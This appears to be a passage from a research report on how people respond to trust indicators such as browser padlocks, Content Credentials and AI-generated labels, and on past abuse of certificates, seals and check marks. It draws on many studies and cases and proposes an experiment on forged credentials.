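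In their surveys, the researchers showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. Some versions had the wrong country code beside the company's name, imitating a fraudster who registers a company of the same name abroad. People's comfort with logging in did not differ significantly between the versions, and at most 8% of people in any group noticed anything strange about the code.

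In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at an address that belonged to tinyurl.com, and 85% identified the site as Google. Seven designs for the address bar, most meant to make the real domain stand out, produced no significant difference in how comfortable people felt. One person was very comfortable "because the URL looks like a Google page should".

Thompson and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study by Xiong and others in which instructions to look at the address bar drew people's eyes to it and modestly improved their detection of fakes. Highlighting the domain name had no detectable effect. People could see the address but often lacked the knowledge to interpret it. Two papers summarise an earlier eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen in opposite ways. Felt and colleagues cite it as showing that most participants looked at the padlock, while Jackson and colleagues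 cite it as showing that users frequently ignore the padlock.

### Why browsers demoted the name and the padlock

Apple's Safari stopped displaying the company name in 2018. *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, August 2019) announced that Chrome 77 would move it into the panel behind the padlock. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, explained that the name did not appear to lead people to make safer choices, took up space and could itself be confusing. The personal finance site Mint, for example, had a certificate in the name of its owner, Intuit. The project also conceded that no single study proved the display useless or beyond improvement.

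Some people in the industry objected. An opinion article in Dark Reading, *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*, argued that browsers should find better uses for verified company details, since ordinary certificates contain none. The article has a point, because the information was still accurate even though people ignored it. But moving it into the panel hid it from nearly everyone. During Google's test, fewer than 5% of users opened the panel, even with the name there to attract clicks. This is discouraging for Content Credentials, whose details also sit behind an icon.

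The padlock followed in 2023, when Chrome 117 replaced it with an icon of two sliders that people associate with settings. By then over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, according to Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites*. Nearly all phishing sites used it too. A mark that appears on almost every genuine site and almost every fake barely helps users tell them apart. Google was also concerned that people read too much into the padlock, and cited research from 2021 in which only 11% understood precisely what it meant. The FBI had warned the public in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had a padlock, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

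The minority of people in von Zezschwitz's survey who mentioned the padlock reported that its absence would put them off buying from an unfamiliar shop. But these purchases were hypothetical, and none of the real bank customers in the 2007 experiment stopped when the padlock disappeared.

### Warnings that interrupt

Full-page warnings work better. They replace the website, so people must decide whether to continue. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million real warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, and a quarter of Chrome's.

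The results for warnings about faulty certificates were much less consistent. People continued past a third of them in Firefox but 70.2% in Chrome, a figure quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013). The researchers suggested that Chrome users either ignored valid warnings or saw too many unnecessary ones. Design alone cannot explain the gap, because the browsers also had different users and different rules for when to warn. But Google later redesigned its certificate warnings and reduced the share of people who continued, according to Thompson and colleagues.

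Smaller experiments had similar results. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, lookalike addresses fooled people 48% of the time without a warning and 11% of the time with a yellow notice that the page was suspicious, although all the participants were looking for fakes. Almost half of the bank customers in the 2007 experiment stopped at the full-page warning. But 15 of the 22 people tested by Dhamija and colleagues dismissed a small pop-up about a certificate without reading it. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers interrupt users when a site's identity is suspicious, instead of expecting them to notice a reassuring mark.

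A photo-checking tool could follow this advice when it finds a revoked certificate or a manifest that does not match the picture. It would have to avoid false alarms, since genuine files such as the Arizona election image can also fail validation. The advice does not help with pictures that have no credentials. Most genuine pictures have none, so a tool that warned about every picture without them would warn almost constantly.

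### From login pages to reposted pictures

The most important limit of the comparison with browsers is that a bank's login page has one right address, or at most a few. A customer who doubts a link can ignore it and type the address they already know. One participant in the study by Dhamija and colleagues did this for every site, sometimes also searching for the organisation's name, and judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly.

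Someone who sees the Courier's bridge photograph on social media has no such address to check. Copies may legitimately appear on hundreds of accounts, in private messages and on other newspapers' sites. The forger's version also appears at the platform's real address, over a properly encrypted connection. It is still worth looking for the picture on the Courier's website, but the newspaper may not have published every picture its photographers took, and the picture may not have come from the Courier.

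Drawn copies of an indicator are also likely to be a bigger problem for pictures than for websites. A browser has a frame that websites cannot normally alter, so a careful user can learn where a real padlock appears. On social media, a fake "Cr" icon can be part of the picture, a few millimetres from where the platform would put a real one.

Motives differ too. Bank customers risked their own money, and most still overlooked the missing padlock and picture. People scrolling through a feed usually lose nothing personally if they believe a false picture, so they have less reason to check and would probably notice even less. A picture editor deciding whether to publish, by contrast, has time to examine the file, training in what a validator's result means, and often a photographer to telephone. None of these experiments tested people doing that kind of work.

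## Experiments on AI labels and Content Credentials

Few experiments have tested Content Credentials or similar displays on ordinary people. One of the first, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng and colleagues, 2023), showed 595 people in the United States and Britain honest and deceptive social media posts, with details of who had made each picture or video and how it had been edited. The details often made people doubt the deceptive posts, especially when they revealed that someone had combined several pictures into one.

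The team also tested provenance records that were incomplete or had failed validation. These records sometimes led people to disbelieve honest posts. Participants tended to confuse the credibility of the record with that of the picture, although a broken record does not make a picture false. An official without a signing key could therefore discredit the Courier's bridge photograph by changing a few pixels in a copy and reposting it with the newspaper's manifest still attached.

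Feng and colleagues invented the signers in their experiment and did not compare genuine signers with forged ones. Their results show how people react to a validator's report, but not whether people would notice an impostor's name in it.

### Credentials beside news pictures

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, conducted in late 2024 with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Participants saw mock-ups of news articles from two real outlets in their country, one highly trusted and one less trusted, such as the BBC and The Sun. Beneath the picture, participants saw no credentials, a small Content Credentials logo, a summary of the picture's source, date and place, or a full panel with a verification statement and an editing history.

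The table shows how much each display raised average ratings on seven-point scales, compared with no credentials.

| Display | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its pictures | Clarity about the picture's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Source details | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.51 |
| Full panel | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2.01 |

The logo did little by itself, and in the United States it did not raise trust in the outlets. Details had a much larger effect, but the researchers wrote their own where an outlet had not published a picture's details, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits to every picture. This was reasonable for a test of page layouts, but it means people gave higher ratings partly because of details nobody had verified. A forger who draws a full panel beside the fake bridge could probably gain a similar benefit, with little more effort than drawing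 the icon.

The effect on trust was also slightly larger for the less trusted outlets. Trattner and colleagues see this as a chance for those outlets to improve their reputations. An unfamiliar impostor might benefit in the same way, but the researchers included no impostors or fake pictures. Most of the articles were about finance, and the panels never gave readers a reason to be suspicious.

The mock-ups also did not require participants to open anything. Browser users rarely opened the equivalent panel for websites, so the small effect of the logo is probably a better guide to everyday use than the effect of the full panel.

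The BBC's *Does provenance build trust?* was less encouraging. It describes a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some gains among people who did not use the BBC. It also reports a trial of 1,200 people in which 83% trusted the media more after seeing Content Credentials. That figure deserves little weight because participants chose to take part and answered three multiple-choice questions.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people recognise the "Cr" icon in a feed, choose to open it and understand what they find. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In focus groups, they asked 18 people from the United States and the European Union how a platform could identify AI images. Many suggested detection software, but only a few mentioned information stored in the file, and some were surprised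 to learn how easily people can remove that information. These participants were unusually comfortable with technology, so the general public probably knows even less.

### The wording of AI labels

AI labels are simpler than credentials because readers don't have to open anything. Researchers have also tested them more thoroughly. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues report two survey experiments conducted with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, while others saw a small banner beneath the image, with different wording for each group. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

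The table shows how much some of the labels reduced belief, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Wording of the label | Experiment | Reduction in belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | October | 0.14 |
| False (reviewed by fact-checkers) | October | 0.23 |
| Manipulated | October | 0.27 |
| Edited or altered, and could mislead | December | 0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | December | 0.34 |

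All the labels reduced belief, but the effects were fairly small. "Manipulated" reduced it significantly more than "AI-generated" did, whereas the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance. Adding a warning that the image could mislead seemed to help, though the combined effect of the label's two parts was no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Telling people only that AI had made an image did not significantly change their stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that this may be what a platform wants if its label is meant only to explain how someone made an image. Such a label is less useful against a hoax. The lead author has since joined Meta, but the finding is unfavorable to Meta's approach, since "AI-generated" was the wording closest to the labels several large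 technology companies were using.

Some participants said they had missed the label at first, even though it was beneath the only post on the screen. More people would probably miss it in a busy feed.

A German experiment in April 2025 found a larger effect for the plain wording. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts each, half with real news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Labels reduced people's belief that a pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations when headed "AI-generated" and by 0.28 when headed "Misleading". The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general reason for caution. This is plausible, but the text under both headings stated that AI had generated the image, so the two labels were more alike than their headings.

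Labels on AI-written text seem to work differently from labels on pictures. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) drew on a random sample of British adults and found a loss of perceived accuracy but few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages were about equally persuasive whether participants believed an AI model had written them, believed a human expert had, or saw no label. These results are compatible with the picture experiments because a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, while a photograph of a ruined bridge is useful as evidence only if a camera recorded the scene.

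### Labels on true stories

An "AI-generated" label describes how a picture was made, so it can appear on a true news report that has an AI illustration. Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading posts, so they could not tell whether their labels made people more discerning or just more doubtful in general.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues addressed this in a survey of 1,354 people in April 2025. Everyone judged the same 24 posts. Each post paired a real or AI-generated image with a true or false claim, and there were six posts for each of the four combinations. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct "AI-generated" labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

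| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Real photograph** | No significant change | Fewer people recognised it as false |
| **AI-generated image** | Fewer people believed it | More people recognised it as false |

The labels helped only with false claims illustrated by AI images. People correctly rejected those claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, so the label changed the answer of only about one in six people who would otherwise have believed the claim. They seem to have treated the label as a weak hint that the claim was false, because the difference would have been far greater if they had read "AI-generated" as meaning "false".

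The hint did not make their judgements better overall. The researchers measured how well people distinguished true claims from false ones with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, and F is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, where 50% is zero. Someone who guesses scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person equally inclined to answer "true" or "false", that would be a drop from about 59% correct to 58%. The difference was barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm. But the result gives no sign that labels help people think more carefully about a claim.

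*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels also reduced belief in political posts whose claims were true and made people less willing to share them. The true claims with AI images are the most artificial part of the study, because the researchers could not find enough real examples and rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. In an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi, labels reduced trust even in true news headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text.

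According to The Debrief, researchers in a smaller experiment asked more than 400 people to judge science posts and found that an AI label made correct posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. The drop for correct posts is consistent with the other research, but the rise for false posts is not. That rise may be specific to science posts, and it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

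### The implied authenticity effect

If a platform labels some AI images, people may assume that the unlabelled ones are real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. The name comes from the "implied truth effect" that Pennycook and others found in 2020, when fact-checking warnings on some false news headlines made the others more believable. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), that effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

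Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment mainly to look for the effect in pictures. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, were labelled. The researchers compared ratings of unlabelled pictures with ratings of the same pictures by people who saw no labels. On a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic), labels on other pictures raised ratings of unlabelled pictures by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is about a fifth the size of a label's direct effect.

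Someone spreading a fake would benefit if people also believed unlabelled AI images more. Belief in those images rose by only 0.011, which was not statistically significant, while belief in real photographs rose by a significant 0.024. Greater belief in real photographs would be welcome, but the difference between the two increases was not significant, and the researchers caution that their sample was too small to settle the matter. Participants were also young and well educated, averaging 31 years old.

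These figures allow a rough estimate of when partial labelling could backfire. In the same experiment, a label lowered an AI image's rating by about 0.091. If each unlabelled AI image gained 0.019, five of them would together gain slightly more than one labelled image lost, so a platform that labelled fewer than about one in six of its AI images would increase total belief in them. With a gain of 0.011, the threshold falls to about one in nine. Both thresholds assume that the gain stays the same however rarely people see a label, but it would probably shrink as labels became rarer. Still, the estimate suggests that patchy labelling could undo much of the benefit.

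Other results are mixed:

- *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, in a much larger sample.
- Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI images made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. True claims with real photographs did not gain significantly.
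- Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they labelled news headlines.

The second result is the most worrying, because many hoaxes use a real photograph with a false caption. An old picture of a ruined bridge in another country would correctly carry no AI label, and readers might take the lack of a label as evidence that the bridge is in Eastmoor.

In Pennycook's experiment, adding "verified" labels to true headlines removed the implied truth effect, because people no longer read the absence of a warning as approval. This supports displaying Content Credentials alongside AI labels. But doing so would also make a forged "verified" mark more valuable, since readers would learn to look for one.

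### Real pictures with false labels

A reversal attack on the Courier's photograph would put an AI label on a genuine picture. The third group in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues saw similar errors in two of the six images for each of the four kinds of post. Some real photographs carried an "AI-generated" label, and some AI images had no label.

People continued to rely on the labels. They believed more of the false claims illustrated with AI images than did the group that saw only correct labels. But the wrong labels on real photographs did not significantly affect belief in the accompanying claims, whether true or false. This is mildly reassuring about reversal attacks, although each person saw only four mislabeled real photographs, which may have been too few to reveal a small effect.

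Participants were poor at judging whether the labels were reliable. Afterwards, 72% of the group with faulty labels thought that some AI images had gone unlabelled, and 53% thought that some real photographs had been given an AI label. In the group whose labels were all correct, the figures were 67% and 49%. The questions were leading, so the high totals mean little. But the similarity between the groups suggests that people's suspicion had little to do with the actual errors.

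An explicit accusation may do more damage than a small label. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) attached false accusations of misinformation or deepfakery to an authentic video of a political speech. Among the 788 people who completed both rounds of the survey, they found that such accusations could reduce the credibility of genuine material. They did not present the accusations as the work of a particular fact-checker.

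Many people suspect real pictures even without an accusation. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. For some participants, the photograph carried a credit or the AI image carried a label. Many participants believed the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about a picture's origin. Those who thought the picture was AI-generated, rightly or wrongly, were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate the outlet highly. The researchers conclude that beliefs about the picture drive this behaviour, but they did not assign those beliefs at random, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures.

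### The missing experiment on forged credentials

No published experiment seems to have shown people a forged Content Credential, a "Cr" icon pasted beside a fake picture, or a counterfeit page for checking media. None seems to have tested a fake fact-check under a stolen name either, though misinformation research is a large field and such a test may exist. The closest studies each cover part of the problem.

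*This photograph has been altered* tested a forensic label called the "Picture-O-Meter" on 2,440 people, varying its supposed source and where it appeared. The label was invented for the study, so participants could not have recognised it. The researchers concluded that such labels help people judge manipulated images. People were therefore willing to learn from a checker that did not exist, but the researchers did not use the label to present a fake image as authentic.

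The phishing experiment in *Deceit and Deception* came closer to testing a counterfeit verifier. It tested endorsement logos and messages that impersonated an outside company running a programme for a brand, instead of impersonating the brand itself. But its 398 participants judged websites and emails, not news pictures.

A direct test would have to vary several things independently:

| What varies | Versions |
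|---|---|
| Picture | Real photograph, or fake |
| Mark | None, genuine, or forged |
| Verifier named in the mark | A familiar newspaper, or one that participants don't know |
| Check needed to expose a forgery | One click on the post, or a search for the picture on the newspaper's own website |

These make 24 combinations. The most important comparison is between fake pictures with a forged mark and the same pictures without one, which would show how much a forger gains from the mark. Real photographs are necessary too, because otherwise a warning that made people reject every picture would look like a success.

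A good copy of the "Cr" icon looks exactly like a real one, so people who don't check it cannot react differently to the two. The experiment would therefore need to record how many people checked, how long they spent, and whether they understood the result. Researchers could borrow questions from *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) about whether people understood the difference between a creator's own declaration and a flag from detection software. They would also need to send some participants to a convincing fake checking page. In a study of 160 people, Kelly Caine of Clemson University and co-authors compared provenance information on a news page with the same information on a third-party site, but both displays were genuine.

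People who know the Courier may spot a forgery because they remember its web address or notice that the style is wrong, but they also have more reason to trust its name. In interviews for *Designing Media Provenance Indicators to Combat Fake Media*, people used the source as one of their main ways to judge text, pictures and video. This suggests that a forged mark would persuade more people if it carried the name of a familiar newspaper than an unfamiliar one, at least until someone checked.

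The experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, with each person rating one picture. It would also have to hide its purpose from participants until the end. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants to look for false claims, and people who know they are looking for forgeries will probably check far more often than people scrolling through a feed.

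## Records of copied certificates, seals and check marks

Criminals have misused older trust marks for more than two decades, and records of these cases partly make up for the lack of experiments. They got real marks cheaply, stole or bought signing credentials, broke into a certificate authority, and applied for seals from an issuer that hardly checked applicants.

### The chance that a marked item is genuine

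A mark helps only if it is more common on genuine items than on fakes. Let g be the genuine share of all items, a the share of genuine items that carry the mark, and c the share of fakes that carry it. The chance that a marked item is genuine is then

g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·c).

Suppose that 90% of items are genuine, and that 5% of the genuine items and 10% of the fakes carry the mark. Out of 1,000 items, 45 of the 900 genuine ones and 10 of the 100 fakes are marked. About 82% of the 55 marked items are therefore genuine, compared with 90% of all items. The mark is evidence that an item is fake, even though most marked items are genuine.

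A mark makes an item less likely to be genuine whenever the share of fakes that carry it (c) is greater than the share of genuine items that carry it (a), whatever share of all items is genuine (g). If a and c are equal, the mark carries no information. The numbers here are only illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured a or c for Content Credentials. In this example, either cutting c from 10% to 1% or raising a from 5% to 50% would bring the chance that a marked item is genuine to about 98%.

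### Padlocks on phishing sites

In the third quarter of 2016, only 3% of phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed a padlock. A year later, almost 25% did, according to NetSec.news, which cites an analysis of 54,631 phishing sites by the security company PhishLabs. The share reached 83% by the end of 2020 and then levelled off, with 82% in the second quarter of 2021, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021) from APWG, an industry association that collects reports of phishing.

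Phishers could get genuine certificates without forging them. Some providers issue certificates for free and check only that the applicant controls the domain name, and a phisher who registers a lookalike address does control it. Certificates of this kind made up 94.5% of those on phishing sites in early 2021.

In 2016, the padlock was probably fairly good evidence that a site was genuine. In the third quarter of 2020, HTTPS became more common on phishing sites than on websites in general, according to PhishLabs, so c exceeded a when counted by site. The padlock would look like better evidence if counted by visit, because people spend much of their time on large sites that use HTTPS. But even if 95% of visits to genuine sites and 83% of visits to phishing sites showed a padlock, seeing one would raise a 90% chance that a site was genuine only to 91%.

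PhishLabs found only 11 phishing sites with extended validation certificates, which also name a company. All 11 were legitimate sites that had been hacked. The stricter checks for these certificates may have kept criminals out, or criminals may have seen no point in applying, since Chrome had by then moved the company's name out of sight.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

A mark can also fail through adverse selection, which occurs when the least deserving applicants want it most. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this in TRUSTe's privacy seals. TRUSTe sold the seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves.

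Edelman compared TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list with safety ratings for about half a million popular sites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, whose software installed the programs that each site offered and checked for spyware. It also entered a different email address in every web form and counted the junk mail each address received.

| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
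| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |

In the formula, g is 97.5%, a is 0.17% and c is 0.38%. A site with the seal therefore had a 94.6% chance of being trustworthy, compared with 97.5% for a site without it, so sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. One "free gift" site with the seal sent 485 emails a week to a test address.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. The rejection rate doesn't answer the charge, because it doesn't show how many bad applicants got through. A better objection would have been that TRUSTe certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, so a site could keep TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that ordinary users take a seal as a general sign of good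 conduct, which fits what researchers found about the padlock. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Another possible explanation is that sites with seals tend to be more complex and so have more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, the association became weaker but remained statistically significant.

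TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy as their number grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of 319 a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour. The decline probably happened because well-known early members gave the seal a reputation that worse sites then paid to share. TRUSTe had little reason to stop them, since it earned a fee only for sites it approved. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

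A rival seal, BBBOnLine's privacy programme, assessed applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy, a lower rate than the average for other sites, though with so few members the difference could be due to chance. The strict checking was also slow, and the programme had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman studied it. It later closed to new applicants.

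### Stolen and bought signing certificates

The closest precedent for a C2PA manifest is the signature on a Windows program, which also relies on a private key, a certificate and a time-stamp. Windows displays the name of a verified publisher, and some antivirus products examine signed programs less closely. A valid signature is therefore useful to someone who distributes malware.

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) reports 189 malware files with correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. It also explains how attackers probably obtained most of those certificates.

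| Probable route | Certificates | Share revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a genuine company's key | 72 | 15% |
| Certificate issued in a real company's name to an impostor | 22 | 41% |
| Certificate issued to a shell company | 5 | 80% |

Three more certificates belonged to developers who unknowingly signed and shipped malware because their own computers were infected. This infection reached 93,016 machines in the researchers' data, of which only 180 belonged to developers.

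The impostors did not usually choose famous names. One certificate named a Korean delivery company that had no reason to sign software, and so no reason to watch for misuse of its name. A small newspaper that has never used Content Credentials would likewise have no reason to check whether someone else was using them in its name.

Kim and colleagues inferred that a certificate was stolen when it had signed both harmless and harmful programs. An attacker who bought a certificate could make it look stolen by signing a few harmless programs, so the table may overstate theft. But eight of the companies they contacted confirmed that the certificates were theirs, and five of those companies had not known about the misuse. The sample included only files that at least 20 antivirus products recognised as malicious, so it would have missed malware whose signature hid it well.

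Some attackers buy signing certificates on an underground market. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading sellers there.

The problem has continued on a much larger scale. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million signed malicious files, including 1.3 million classed as malware rather than just unwanted software. It found 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities that had been used to sign malware. The authorities had revoked 17.6% of these, compared with 24% in the 2017 study. The 2026 paper used a looser definition of malware, so the lower rate doesn't prove that revocation has got worse, but revocation plainly still lags behind abuse.

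Several of the reasons bear directly on Content Credentials:

- A time-stamp keeps a signature valid after the certificate expires. Honest publishers need this, but it also means that malware can pass the check for years unless someone revokes the certificate.
- An authority has to choose the date from which a revocation applies. A late date leaves some malware valid, and an early one invalidates honest programs. When the authority revoked the stolen certificate behind Stuxnet, a famous piece of sabotage software, it also invalidated legitimate programs that the owner had signed after the theft.
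- Some certificates can no longer be revoked at all. An authority signs its revocation notices with a certificate of its own, and once that expires it may have to destroy the key. Zhao and colleagues call the certificates left behind "ghost certificates". They made up 39% of the abused certificates that were still unrevoked.
- Attackers apply again under slightly different names. They swapped "LLC" for its Russian equivalent, "OOO", replaced a capital I with a small l, or inserted a special character that looks like an ordinary space. After one authority revoked an attacker's first two certificates, the attacker got 16 more from the same authority.

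Attackers often copied a signature from another program instead. The copy doesn't match its new file, so any proper check exposes it. Kim and colleagues added copied signatures to five known ransomware samples, and 34 antivirus products each missed at least one sample they had detected without the signature. In the later study, about 82% of the signed malware files had a signature that did not match the file or that Windows could not recognise. The crudest counterfeit was thus by far the most common, presumably because it takes little effort and some software doesn't check signatures properly. Pasting a "Cr" icon beside a picture is just as easy and can also work when nobody checks it.

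### The break-in at DigiNotar

An attacker who controls a certificate authority doesn't need to steal keys one at a time. In 2011 an attacker took control of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and government services. The most complete account is *Black Tulip* (2012), an investigation by the security company Fox-IT for DigiNotar and the Dutch interior ministry.

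The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the part that held the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. In *Operation Black Tulip*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

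DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. Attackers used it for weeks to pose as Google to people in Iran, whose browsers accepted the fake sites as genuine. The attackers could have read private email and collected passwords. The attack became public on 28 August, when someone posted the contents of the certificate online.

Reports often give the number of victims as 300,000. The figure comes from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, whose browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the false Google certificate was still valid. Fox-IT calls this a very rough approximation, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent the query. C2PA makes this kind of online revocation check optional to protect privacy. The checks did reveal who had been visiting what they took to be Google, which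 is the kind of exposure C2PA wants to avoid, but without them nobody could have estimated the scale of the attack.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same machines. The intruder might even have made certificates that were almost indistinguishable from real ones. No one could list every certificate to revoke, so the only safe response was to stop trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those of its honest customers. Browser makers and the Dutch government did so, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Browsers later adopted public logs of certificates, which make false ones easier to discover.

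C2PA could remove a failed authority from its trust list in the same way. The Dutch case suggests that the decision can come quickly once the facts are public, but that most of the harm happens before then. In that case, 49 days passed between the first false certificate and the public exposure.

### Twitter's paid check mark

Twitter introduced its blue check mark in 2009 to deal with impostors. To get one, an account's owner had to be notable and prove their identity, for example with a photograph of a driving licence. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the mark to American users for $8 a month without asking for proof of identity, though its new rules still prohibited impersonation.

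An account called @EliLillyandCo bought a Twitter verification check mark and announced that insulin was now free. The real Eli Lilly is one of the largest makers of insulin, and patients and health workers reacted with hope and confusion. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account, according to *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

Eli Lilly's shares lost billions of dollars in value on unusually heavy trading, and many retellings blame the tweet, but the fall alone doesn't establish its cause. Xiao and colleagues, who mention the fall, caution in a footnote that it is difficult to work out how the tweet, the company's shares and movements in other healthcare shares were related. A convincing test would compare Eli Lilly with similar companies, minute by minute, around the time the tweet spread. Without such a test, the tweet's effect on the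 company's value remains unclear, although the impersonation and the confusion are well documented.

The researchers surveyed 299 Americans in January 2023, two months after the change. More than half wrongly believed the blue mark still required proof of identity. Over 80% misunderstood the new gold and grey marks, which Twitter had introduced for organisations and governments. The sample matched the US population in age, gender and race, but it came from an online survey panel, whose members probably know more about the internet than most people.

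They also compared which of 2.85 million accounts had the mark before and after the change. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies, posted conservative politics or praised Musk were disproportionately likely to gain it. Political sympathy with the new owner may explain much of this. The cryptocurrency accounts look more like TRUSTe's worst customers, with a product to sell and a reason to seek credibility from a mark, although promoting cryptocurrency is not in itself fraud.

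The check mark may never have made people more likely to believe a post. Xiao and colleagues cite two 2019 studies in which it had no significant effect on how credible people found tweets. That limits what a scammer gains from a mark on an account in an unknown name. It is less reassuring about impersonation, where the mark only has to persuade people that the account belongs to Eli Lilly, because they may then believe the post on the strength of the company's name.

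By 2024 most American users had noticed that the policy had changed, though many still thought that the platform, by then called X, checked people's identities. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One breach was the design of the check mark. The Commission found that anyone could pay for "verified" status without meaningful checks, as SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports. The other two concerned advertising records and researchers' access to data.

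X had 60 working days to propose a remedy for the check mark (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). On 15 July 2026, the EU announced that it had accepted corrective measures from X (Lecourrier.vn, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). Two weeks later, the European consumer organisation BEUC was still warning about the mark. BEUC believes that scammers exploit people's confusion about what the mark means, and that the greater danger is how X's algorithm treats accounts that have it (Samyn and Rossetti, *Renting credibility*, 2026).

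X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, and that the Commission promised to defend its decision.

A platform can charge for a verification mark without making it unreliable. Meta also began selling verification in 2023 and dropped its requirement that accounts be notable, but it still required them to be authentic. Twitter's mistake was to remove the identity check while keeping the symbol people associated with it.

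### Gmail's sender check mark

In May 2023 Gmail began showing a blue check mark beside some companies' logos in email. To qualify, a company had to prove it owned the logo and protect its domain name against impersonation. Within about a month Chris Plummer, a security engineer, received a scam email that imitated the delivery company UPS and carried the mark.

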